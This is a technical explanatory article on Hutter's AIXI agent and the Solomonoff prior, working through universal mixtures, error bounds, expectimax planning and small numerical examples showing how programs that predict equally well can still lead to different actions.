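# AIXI and the Solomonoff prior: why programs that predict equally well can lead to different actions

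## Predicting with all programs at once: the Solomonoff prior

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent acts step by step in a world it does not know. After each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it aims to maximize its total reward. To predict what will happen, it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighted set of programs. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what an agent with unlimited computing power would do and where even that agent would go wrong.

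One problem for AIXI is that two programs with the same predictive record can lead to different actions. The agent can test a program only against the results of what it has done, but it plans using what the program implies about things it has not done. The explanation depends on AIXI's method of prediction, which is older than AIXI and has nothing to do with agents. It comes from Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964).

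### Program length as prior weight

Solomonoff studied sequence prediction, the problem of predicting the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols before it. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives tomorrow's weather, stock prices and the IQ-test puzzle 1, 4, 9, 16 as examples. Leike (2016) argues in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that almost any learning problem fits this form, because anything a computer can store can be written as a string of bits.

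A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of weighted hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible next bit after any string of earlier bits. Bayes' rule determines how the weights change as data come in, but not which hypotheses to include or what their initial weights should be. Solomonoff included every computable hypothesis and used program length to set the initial weights. His 1964 paper contained few rigorous results, as he acknowledged. The theorems came later, from Leonid Levin around 1970, Solomonoff in 1978 and Hutter since 2001.

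Program length only makes sense relative to a machine. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that simulate other computers. Fix one and call it U. The description length K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print that object and stop; most authors call it Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million ones has a small K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, since no program does much better than to contain the record. Hypotheses have description lengths too, because each one corresponds to a program that calculates its probabilities. The Solomonoff prior gives hypothesis ν the weight

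w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

so each extra bit of description halves the weight. Hutter presents this as a settlement between two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and accordingly no hypothesis starts at zero. Ockham preferred simple explanations, and accordingly simple ones start higher.

The weights must sum to at most 1 to act as probabilities. The standard way to ensure this is to use a machine whose programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Without this restriction, all 2^n bit strings of length n could count as programs of weight 2^(−n), so each length would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite. To see why the restriction works, imagine generating bits by tossing a fair coin. The sequence starts with a given program of length n with probability 2^(−n), and it can start with at most one program, so these probabilities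 add up to at most 1. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10 and 110, the total would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Different hypotheses have different shortest programs, so the same limit, called Kraft's inequality, holds for the weights 2^(−K). A total below 1 doesn't affect predictions, because they depend only on the ratios between weights.

### The universal mixture in two forms

Solomonoff's original list held all computable probability distributions. No program can enumerate exactly these, because no general procedure can tell whether a piece of code will ever finish its calculation. As Hutter describes it, Levin avoided this problem by relaxing two requirements to admit slightly more to the list.

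A semimeasure relaxes the requirement that probabilities add up to one by allowing them to add up to less. After some string, it might give probability 0.5 to the next bit being 0 and 0.3 to it being 1. The missing 0.2 is the probability that no further bit comes, because a program can print a few bits and then run forever without printing another.

The other relaxation is that a program only has to approximate the values, not calculate them exactly. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can produce estimates that rise towards its true value, even if there is no way to tell how close they are. For example, we could run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to a running total when it prints the string of interest. The total never falls, but we can't be sure it has stopped rising, because another program may print the string later.

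Lower semicomputable semimeasures can be listed by machine, and their weighted sum belongs to the same class. This sum is the universal mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

Here ν runs over the whole class, and ν(x) is the probability under ν that a sequence begins with the string x. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

The second form has no explicit list of hypotheses. Take a universal machine that reads its input one bit at a time and writes output it can never erase, and let coin tosses supply the input. Then define M(x) as the probability that the output begins with x. Written as a sum,

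M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

over the programs p that print x and possibly more after it. The sum takes only minimal programs, so an input that has already produced x does not count again with extra bits on the end.

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) splits the sum to show why random typing amounts to weighing hypotheses. Every input that produces output consists of a code for some machine T followed by an input for T. The coin tosses produce the code for T with probability 2^(−length of the code), and the remaining tosses act as random input to T. T's output then follows some lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure comes from some T. The tosses therefore in effect draw a hypothesis, favouring those with short codes, and then draw data from it, so the probability of a string is again a weighted sum over hypotheses. It was already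 known from Levin's work that ξ and M agree up to a constant factor, meaning that each is at most a fixed multiple of the other for every string. The paper added that the two constructions yield exactly the same family of priors when the machine in one and the weights in the other can be chosen freely.

The second form needs no special treatment of chance, even though each fixed input gives a fixed output. Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that some inputs are samplers, which begin with code that uses the bits after it as its source of randomness. For example, a short program that copies the rest of its input to the output behaves as a fair coin.

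Many authors call both the weights and M "the Solomonoff prior". Leike suggests "Solomonoff mixture" as a better name for M. The distinction is worth keeping, because the prior is the set of weights and M, the universal mixture, is the sum that uses them.

All terms of the sum are non-negative, so deleting all but one can only lower it. Hence, for every hypothesis ν in the class and every string x,

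ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

This property is called dominance. The mixture may give the data a lower probability than the best hypothesis does, but only by a constant factor, however long the data run. The main guarantees all follow from dominance.

### An update by hand

Suppose only three programs existed. Program A is 5 bits long and prints ones forever. Program B is 8 bits long and repeats the block 1110 forever. Program C is 12 bits long and prints 1110, then zeros forever. Their prior weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/4096, in the ratio 128 : 16 : 1. The table gives these weights rescaled to total 100%.

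| Program | Length | Output | Before any data | After 111 | After 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 11111111… | 88.3% | 88.3% | 0% |
| B | 8 bits | 11101110… | 11.0% | 11.0% | 94.1% |
| C | 12 bits | 11100000… | 0.7% | 0.7% | 5.9% |

A hypothesis's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one. The first three ones leave the weights unchanged, because all three programs assigned them probability one. The mixture then assigns an 88.3% probability to the fourth bit being 1, but it is 0. Program A assigned that bit probability zero, so its weight drops to zero and stays there. Only programs B and C still have weight, and the mixture now assigns a 94.1% probability to the fifth bit being 1.

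B outweighs C by 16 to 1, which is 2^(12−8). This ratio is the same as before the four observations because B and C made the same predictions for all four. When two hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything observed, the ratio of their weights depends only on the prior.

Hypotheses that involve chance lose weight more gradually. A fair-coin hypothesis of 5 bits would lose half its weight at each step, whichever bit came next, so no data could rule it out completely. On the scale of the ratio above, it would start at 128 and fall to 8 after four bits, between B's 16 and C's 1.

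### How many mistakes the mixture makes

Suppose program C generates the true sequence and the predictor always guesses the more probable bit. The predictor gets the fourth and fifth bits wrong. After that, only C is left, so the predictor makes no more errors.

Leike gives a short argument that the predictor makes at most about K(x) wrong predictions over any infinite deterministic computable sequence x, where K(x) is the description length of x. ("About" covers a constant that depends on the details of the machine.) Whenever the predictor is wrong, the bit that actually came had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole string so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at no more than 1 and, by dominance, never falls below 2^(−K(x)), so it can halve at most K(x) times. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the digits of π in binary, the predictor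 makes at most roughly 1,000 mistakes on them, without being given any information about π in advance.

The bound does not determine when the mistakes occur. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, the probability M assigns to a 0 as the next bit is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n, this is below 1/n. It jumps at numbers with short descriptions, such as 2^20, because "print ones for 2^20 steps, then a zero" is a short program that correctly predicts the first 2^20 bits. The jumps have a finite sum, so few of them can be large.

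The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one image with a description length of a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors. But after one copy of the image, the data contain nearly all of the description, and a refined bound that counts only the missing description length limits the remaining errors to a small constant.

Counting wrong guesses is less useful when the source is random. Even someone who knows the exact bias of a coin goes on guessing wrongly forever. The better comparison is between the mixture's probability for the next bit and the true one. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that for any computable source the expected squared difference between them, added up over all steps, is finite. Hutter gives a close relative of the theorem with an explicit constant. Let h be the squared difference between the square roots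 of the two probabilities, summed over the possible next symbols. Then, for a true source μ,

the sum over all steps of the expected h ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

The proof uses dominance again. The true source's probability for the data is at most 2^(K(μ)) times the mixture's, so the natural logarithm of their ratio is at most K(μ) · ln 2, however long the data run. The expected logarithm is a sum of one term per step, and each term is at least as large as the expected h at that step. The expected values of h therefore also sum to at most K(μ) · ln 2. Since they are never negative, they must shrink to zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. For a source with a 100-bit description, the total is at most 69.3, so the expected h can exceed 0.01 at no more than 6,931 steps.

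Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that the mixture makes finitely many wrong guesses on a computable source whenever a predictor that knows the source does. When both make infinitely many errors, the mixture's excess grows only like the square root of the informed predictor's errors. Another prior could not do much better. Hutter notes that for most sources, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

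The bounds for random sources are averages over the sequences a source might produce. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (Milovanov, 2020) shows that a universal mixture can predict badly along an individual sequence that counts as random for its source under Martin-Löf's standard definition, and proposes a different predictor that avoids this. The bounds also require the source to be computable. For any predictor, there is a sequence that always continues with the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability. When the predictor is the universal mixture, no program prints this sequence, since otherwise the K(x) bound would apply.

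### Changing the machine

Every K above depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem bounds how much. Let V be another universal machine. Some program for U interprets programs written for V, so putting that interpreter in front of any V-program makes it run on U. The same works in the other direction, so the description lengths K on the two machines differ by at most a constant c, which is about the length of the longer interpreter and is the same for every object. Changing machines therefore changes the weights by a factor of at most 2^c and increases the error bounds by at most about c.

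The constant c can be large, which weakens this reassurance. Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. In the example above, a machine on which A takes 12 bits and C takes 5 reverses the forecast. After 1110, the mixture gives 88.9% to a 0, whereas on the first machine it gave 94.1% to a 1. The fifth bit still eliminates B or C on both machines. Leike observes that this kind of induction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of machine.

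The success depends on the fifth bit arriving whatever the predictor guessed. Leike calls this the passive setting, in which the predictor's outputs have no effect on the sequence. A bad prior causes some wrong guesses, but the evidence that corrects it still arrives. AIXI's hypotheses instead take the agent's actions as input and assign probabilities only to what the agent receives in response. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out this difference. An agent that avoids an action may never receive the data that would correct its beliefs about that action, so a bad choice of machine can do permanent harm.

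## How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined decision theory with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. An agent that knows the probabilities governing its world can use decision theory to work out the best action. Solomonoff's theory gives good predictions when those probabilities are unknown. The paper replaced the true probabilities in decision theory with Solomonoff's universal mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), and "AIXI" is "AIξ" spelled out. The mixture first needed an input for actions, because the hypotheses of a sequence predictor don't include actions.

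### The interaction loop

At step t the agent outputs an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, for every history and next action. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets, and the observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

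*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two machines that share two tapes. At each step, the agent writes an action on one tape. The environment's program reads the action and writes a percept on the other tape, which the agent reads before the next step begins. Each machine also has a private work tape. A machine can read only what the other has already written, so the environment's program has read only the first five actions when it writes the fifth percept. Hutter calls machines that keep to this order chronological.

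This rule excludes hypotheses on which today's percept depends on tomorrow's action. A program can still use the entire past, so the first action may affect the thousandth percept. Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, assumes instead that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. An agent can then learn by returning to the same situation many times. Hutter had in mind an agent with actions and percepts as rich as video images, about 2^16 bits per step, and a lifetime of about 2^32 steps. There would be around 2^65536 possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent would almost never meet the same one twice. It has to generalize, which it does by using programs that also make predictions for situations that have never occurred.

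### Actions cost a program nothing

An environment ν gives the percepts e₁…eₜ a probability once someone supplies the actions:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

Everything to the right of the double bar is input. Each factor on the right-hand side is the probability of a percept, not an action. Leike warns in a footnote that an environment is therefore not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. For example, suppose there are two actions, left and right. The percept probabilities sum to one for each action, so their total over both actions is two.

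Wyeth and Hutter describe what may be the simplest interesting environment, in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. Suppose the agent chooses a million actions by tossing a coin. Any program that printed the percepts without reading the actions would almost certainly need about a million bits. A program that copies its input gives the percepts probability one and needs only a few bits, and its prior weight depends only on that length.

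The programs AIXI runs therefore do not output its actions, and a program's weight does not depend on how well it could predict them. Some other agents use hypotheses that also predict the agent's own actions.

The universal mixture over environments looks almost like Solomonoff's:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

where ν runs over all lower semicomputable chronological environments. As before, there is a second form that agrees with this one up to a constant factor. It adds up 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that write e₁…eₜ when they read a₁…aₜ. Some readers might expect K in the second form too. Hutter explains that it isn't necessary, because every program has an equivalent whose length is about the K of the program, and the sum already contains that equivalent.

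### How percepts change the weights

After a history H = a₁e₁…aₜeₜ, the posterior weight of an environment is

w(ν | H) = 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

This is Bayes' rule again, with the actions as fixed conditions. The actions are part of the history, but they don't count as evidence about the environment because the policy gives them the same probability in every environment. The probability of the whole history is the policy's probability for the actions multiplied by the environment's probability for the percepts, so the policy's factor cancels when two environments are compared. Suppose a policy takes the observed actions with probability 0.01, and two environments give the resulting percepts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The whole history then has probability 0.008 under one environment and 0.002 under the other, which is the same 4 to 1 ratio as for the percepts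 alone.

The convergence theorem for sequence prediction carries over to any computable environment. Hutter remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof, which works for any sequence of actions but only covers predictions along the history the agent actually produces. He also says that even if the predictions converge, this is not enough to make AIXI's behaviour converge to that of an agent that knows the environment.

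### Planning by expectimax

Suppose the agent will live until step m, and it is now at step m. It only has to compare the expected reward of each action and take the best. At step m − 1 it also has to consider where each action leaves it. For each possible percept, it adds the reward it would get now to the best expected reward it could get afterwards. Then it averages over percepts. Repeating this calculation back to the present gives the value V of a history H:

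V(H) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | H, a) · [r + V(Hae)].

The sum runs over the possible percepts e, and r is the reward in e. ξ(e | H, a) is the mixture's probability for e after history H and action a, and Hae is the history with that action and percept added. After step m, V is zero. AIXI takes the action that attains the maximum, and if several do, it can take any of them.

Writing out all the steps at once gives the expectimax formula for the action at step t:

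aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{eₜ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Each max or sum ranges over the symbol attached to it, and argmax returns the action that gives the maximum instead of the maximum itself. The actions and percepts before step t are those that occurred. Strictly, the formula should divide by the mixture's probability for those past percepts, but this number is the same for every candidate action, so it cannot change which is best.

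The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action. For example, suppose an agent can open a box at step 1, see whether a coin inside shows heads or tails, and name the side at step 2 for a reward of 1. Choosing the best answer for each side of the coin and then averaging gives the correct expected reward, 1. Averaging over the coin before choosing would give 0.5, because any fixed answer is right half the time.

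The formula adds up the rewards to the horizon m because the next reward alone is often a poor guide. In Hutter's chess example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a win and nothing before the end of the game. An agent that maximized only its next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another.

No policy has a higher value under the mixture than AIXI's. At the last step, no policy can do better than the maximum over actions. Given this, no policy can do better than the maximum at the step before, and so on back to the first. Leike also proves a useful identity for any policy π:

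value of π under ξ = Σ w(ν | H) · (value of π in ν).

The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by each environment's posterior probability. AIXI follows the policy that maximizes this average.

### How far ahead to look

A fixed lifetime m is the simplest horizon, but it requires choosing a value for m. Hutter also considers an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Its plans can change for no good reason. If it looks ten steps ahead, it ignores the reward at step 11 when it plans at step 1, but counts that reward when it plans at step 2.

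Discounting avoids the problem by giving the reward at each step k a fixed weight γₖ, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. The agent then maximizes γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …, without any final step. Because each reward's weight stays the same over time, the agent doesn't change its plan for a history just because it has reached that history. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₖ = γᵏ for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 rewards carry 99% of the remaining weight, however old the agent is. If γₖ = 1/k² instead, an agent at step t gives about half of the remaining weight to the next t rewards, so it looks further ahead as it gets older. Leike assumes that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and percepts. Together with discounting, these assumptions guarantee that a best policy exists.

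Hutter considers the horizon the only important choice left open in AIXI's definition. He describes the dependence on the universal machine as slight, a view disputed in later work on bad priors.

### One mixture with two jobs

AIXI uses the same ξ to update its weights and to plan, but the two calculations use different parts of it. To update the weights, AIXI needs the probability each environment assigned to the observed percepts, given the actions the agent took. To plan, it needs each environment's probabilities for the percepts that could follow every sequence of actions the agent could still take. With two actions, two possible percepts and ten steps to go, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible continuations, only one of which will occur. AIXI updates an environment's weight using only the observed history, but applies that weight to the environment's predictions for all of these continuations.

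A small example shows both calculations. Suppose there are two steps, two actions (left and right), and only three programs, D, E and F. Their lengths are invented, as in the earlier example, and each percept is only a reward.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Rescaled | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/7 (57.1%) | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2/7 (28.6%) | 0.5 | 1 |
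| F | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/7 (14.3%) | 0 | 1 |

Both actions have an expected reward of 3/7 at the first step. Left gives 0.5 under D and E, which have a combined weight of 6/7, and right gives 1 under E and F, which have a combined weight of 3/7. The choice therefore depends only on the second step. The next table lists each possible result of the first step, the weights after it, and the best remaining action.

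| First action | Reward received | Probability | Weights afterwards | Best second action | Its expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 6/7 | D 66.7%, E 33.3% | Left | 0.5 |
| Left | 0 | 1/7 | F 100% | Right | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 4/7 | D 100% | Left | 0.5 |
| Right | 1 | 3/7 | E 66.7%, F 33.3% | Right | 1 |

If the agent starts with left, its expected second reward is (6/7 × 0.5) + (1/7 × 1) = 4/7, so the value of left is 3/7 + 4/7 = 1. If it starts with right, its expected second reward is (4/7 × 0.5) + (3/7 × 1) = 5/7, so the value of right is 3/7 + 5/7 = 8/7. AIXI therefore goes right first. If it receives 1, it goes right again. Otherwise, it switches to left.

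Going right has a higher value because its result distinguishes D from the other two programs, and the best second action depends on that distinction. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call AIXI's exploration implicit because the formula has no separate reward for information. Reducing uncertainty raises an action's value when AIXI expects to get more reward by using what it learns. AIXI stops exploring once it expects no further gain, which may be too soon. Leike points out that AIXI explores when that is the best policy under its own prior, which is not the same as exploring its environment completely.

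The example also shows how AIXI differs from an agent that acts on the simplest program consistent with its data. Such an agent would start with D, on which left is clearly best, so it would go left, and its value under the mixture would be 1 instead of 8/7. Leike treats a related rule, minimum description length, as a separate method. It selects the environment ν that minimizes K(ν) plus the number of bits needed to encode the percepts using ν. AIXI never selects a single environment, and Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes its learning as the elimination of programs that conflict with the history. All the other programs keep their share of the weight, and the full mixture always contains infinitely many of them.

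After the agent goes right and receives a reward of 1, the weights of E and F stay in their initial ratio of 2 : 1. The two programs still predict different results for going left. The agent goes right again and never finds out which program is correct, though here knowing would not change its reward.

### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy when the environments are weighted by its own prior. Genewein and colleagues say that its optimality means only this, and that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. In the example, D is the most probable program. If D is the true environment, AIXI earns 0 and then 0.5, whereas going left twice would have earned 1. AIXI takes that risk because it earns 2 if either E or F is true.

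Hutter argues that people already accept this kind of optimality in bandit problems, where an agent chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The traditional Bayesian solution starts with a uniform prior over those chances and maximizes the expected total payout. Many consider this solution optimal, and AIXI does the same with a simplicity prior over environments. The comparison is fair, but the quality of AIXI's actions still depends on the quality of its prior.

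The error bounds for prediction limit the damage a prior can do, but Hutter uses a pair of environments, which he calls heaven and hell, to show that no similar bound can hold for rewards. In one environment, taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and taking action 1 first leads to 0 forever. In the other, the results are reversed. Both have short descriptions. Whichever action a policy takes first, it earns nothing in one of the two environments, while an agent that knew the environment would earn the maximum. The agent learns from its first percept which environment it is in, but its later actions cannot change its rewards.

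Hutter nevertheless conjectured, as his main claim, that AIXI is universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He had proved a weaker property called Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike later showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. A more informative result for narrower classes is that if some single policy eventually reaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, then a Bayesian agent whose mixture covers just that class does so too. Bandit problems meet this condition, but a class containing both heaven and hell does not, because no single policy succeeds in both.

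AIXI still serves as a reference point. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because it chooses its actions using the same environments and weights. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter, use AIXI as the theoretical upper limit when they discuss how AI might develop beyond human level. They argue that training a large model to predict text approximates the universal predictor with limited resources, and that adding planning to such a model would supply the other part of AIXI. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they concede that modern AI developments mostly do not come from this theory. They also mention the objection that average performance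 over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in the actual world.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AIXI, which has no limit on its capacity, with agents that run as computations inside their environment. Such an agent always has less capacity than the world around it and has to keep adapting.

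## Why equal predictions leave behaviour open

In the example with programs D, E and F, AIXI never found out whether E or F was correct, and knowing would not have changed its reward. With slightly different rewards, the same ignorance can make the agent lose half of the reward it could get at every step, forever. The formula for the posterior weights explains why.

### The odds between equivalent environments

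Take two environments, ν₁ and ν₂, with description lengths K₁ and K₂. The mixture's probability for the data appears in both posterior weights, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

w(ν₁ | H) / w(ν₂ | H) = 2^(K₂ − K₁) · ν₁(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ν₂(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and only the second factor depends on the data. Two environments are predictively equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to the percepts, given the actions the agent actually took. The second factor is then 1, so the odds remain 2^(K₂ − K₁) however many steps the agent has taken.

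This also holds when chance is involved. Suppose both environments give a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and a reward of 0 otherwise, and the agent receives 70 ones and 30 zeros in some order. That exact sequence has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−27) under each environment, so both weights are multiplied by the same number and their ratio stays the same. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this fact in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to construct a prior that keeps AIXI on a policy of their choice.

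Equivalent environments can respond differently to counterfactual actions, which are actions the agent could take at some history but does not. After an untried action, one environment may give a reward of 1 forever while its equivalent gives 0 forever. AIXI needs these predictions to plan, but nothing in its record tests them.

Every environment has rivals that predict equally well. One rival to the true environment μ is identical except that all later rewards are 0 if the agent ever takes action 1. While the agent avoids action 1, the two environments make the same predictions. The rival's shortest description is at most as long as that of μ plus the description of the exception. If the exception takes 12 bits, the rival keeps at least 1/4,096 of the weight of μ, however much data the agent collects without taking action 1. Such data therefore cannot bring the posterior weight of μ arbitrarily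 close to one.

### Three programs and an untried action

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1. It has always taken action 0 and always received 0.5. Perhaps someone else chose its earlier actions. The expectimax formula gives AIXI's next action after any history, including those AIXI would not have produced itself. Three programs fit the record, again with invented lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
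|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 8/11 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 12 bits | 2/11 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 13 bits | 1/11 | 0.5 | 0 |

The prior weights are in the ratio 8:2:1. All three programs assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, so the posterior weights are in the same ratio.

With one step left, action 0 is worth 0.5 under every program. Action 1 is worth

(8/11 × 0.5) + (2/11 × 1) + (1/11 × 0) = 6/11 ≈ 0.545,

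so AIXI tries it. Now swap the lengths of B and C, so that B has 13 bits and C has 12. Action 1 is then worth

(8/11 × 0.5) + (1/11 × 1) + (2/11 × 0) = 5/11 ≈ 0.455,

and AIXI stays with action 0.

In both versions, the agent has the same record and correctly predicts the same next reward for action 0. Changing two program lengths by one bit each still reverses its action, and a change of universal machine can alter program lengths by far more. For a sequence predictor, one extra bit adds only about one mistake to the error bound.

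### Programs that ignore the action

Program A has 73% of the weight in both versions, but it has no influence on the choice. To see this, subtract the value of action 0 from the value of action 1:

w(A) × 0 + w(B) × 0.5 − w(C) × 0.5 = ½ · [w(B) − w(C)].

AIXI tries action 1 if B is shorter than C, regardless of A's length. If A had 1 bit instead of 10, it would hold 4,096/4,099 of the weight. In the first version, the advantage of action 1 would shrink from 1/22 to 1/8,198. AIXI would still take action 1, because it takes the best action however small the margin.

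Hypothesis A is action-independent, meaning that its percepts do not depend on the agent's actions. Under such a hypothesis, every policy earns the same expected reward, even one that reacts to what it sees. A policy's value under the mixture is a weighted average over hypotheses, so A adds the same amount to every policy's value and does not affect how policies rank at any horizon. A hypothesis can therefore account for nearly all of the agent's predictions without influencing its behaviour. Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* applies this point to models of physics in which the agent's output has no effect.

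The choice then depends on the hypotheses under which actions make a difference, even if together they hold only a millionth of the weight. If B and C had the same length, their effects would cancel and AIXI would be indifferent between the two actions. But nothing in the definition of K guarantees that every program with a bonus for an untried action has a counterpart of equal length with a penalty, and the example shows that a difference of one bit is enough to determine which action AIXI takes.

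### When trying the action pays

The short horizon may explain the refusal in the swapped version, since an agent with more steps ahead could try action 1 once and use the result. Whether trying it helps depends on how long C's penalty lasts.

Suppose m steps remain and, under C, the agent loses only one step's reward each time it takes action 1. Trying action 1 once shows the agent which program is correct. If the reward is 1, the program is B and the agent keeps taking action 1. If it is 0, the program is C and the agent returns to action 0. If it is 0.5, the program is A, and the agent's choice of action doesn't affect its reward. A, B and C contribute 4m/11, m/11 and (m − 1)/11 to the expected total reward from trying action 1, which is therefore (6m − 1)/11. The expected total from never trying it is m/2. Trying it gives (m − 2)/22 more, so it is the better choice when m exceeds 2.

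Now suppose the penalty under C is permanent, so a single use of action 1 reduces all later rewards to 0. C then contributes nothing to the value of trying, so that value falls to 5m/11, which is less than m/2 for every m.

| Steps left | Never try action 1 | Try it, one-step penalty | Try it, permanent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.36 |
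| 10 | 5.00 | 5.36 | 4.55 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 54.45 | 45.45 |

The second and third columns show the implicit exploration that Genewein and colleagues describe. A longer future makes information more valuable, because the agent can use it more often. In the last column, a longer future also increases the loss from the possible mistake at exactly the same rate, so it gives the agent no more reason to explore.

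The same calculation works for programs of other lengths. With a one-step penalty, trying has the higher expected reward when m is greater than 2^(K(B) − K(C)). Each extra bit in B doubles the number of steps the agent needs ahead of it. If B is 10 bits longer than C, the agent needs more than 1,024 steps. If the penalty is permanent, m cancels out, and trying has the higher expected reward only if B is shorter than C.

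Whether AIXI tries action 1 also depends on how it discounts future rewards. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 100 times a single reward of 1 now. With a one-step penalty, AIXI therefore tries action 1 if B is 6 bits longer than C, which makes C 64 times as likely as B, but not if B is 7 bits longer, which makes C 128 times as likely. If AIXI does not try action 1 at the first step, it never will, because the odds and the relative weights of future rewards stay the same. An agent with weights of 1/k², whose horizon grows with age, eventually tries action 1 however long B is. If the penalty is permanent and B is longer than C, neither agent ever tries it.

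A theorem in Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives a way to measure how much value the agent loses by not knowing the correct program. The best value achievable under a mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values in the individual environments. The agent could expect that average if it knew the correct program from the start. In the swapped version, the average is 6m/11. With a one-step penalty, an agent that tries action 1 falls short of this average by 1/11 in total, regardless of its lifetime. With a permanent penalty, AIXI stays with action 0, and the shortfall is m/22, which grows with every step.

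The refusal is correct by AIXI's own standard. Hutter also proves that if another policy does better than AIXI in some environments, its weighted gains there cannot exceed its weighted losses in the others. Trying the action with the permanent penalty gains m/2 if B is true and loses m/2 if C is true, and C has twice the weight, so the weighted loss is larger. The arithmetic is right, so anyone who thinks the agent should try the action anyway has to object to the weights.

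### What AIXI learns about its own policy

If B is the true environment in the swapped version with a permanent penalty, AIXI takes action 0 forever. It predicts its own rewards perfectly but earns 0.5 per step when it could have earned 1.

This combination is consistent with the main positive theorem about AIXI's learning, from Hutter's 2005 book. As Leike and Hutter put it, AIXI learns to predict its environment with a small total number of errors, "but only on policy". A history is on-policy if the agent's own policy can produce it, and off-policy otherwise. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but in general not the value of counterfactual ones.

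Leike later proved a stronger version. Let π be any policy and μ any environment in the class, and let π act in μ. Then, with probability one,

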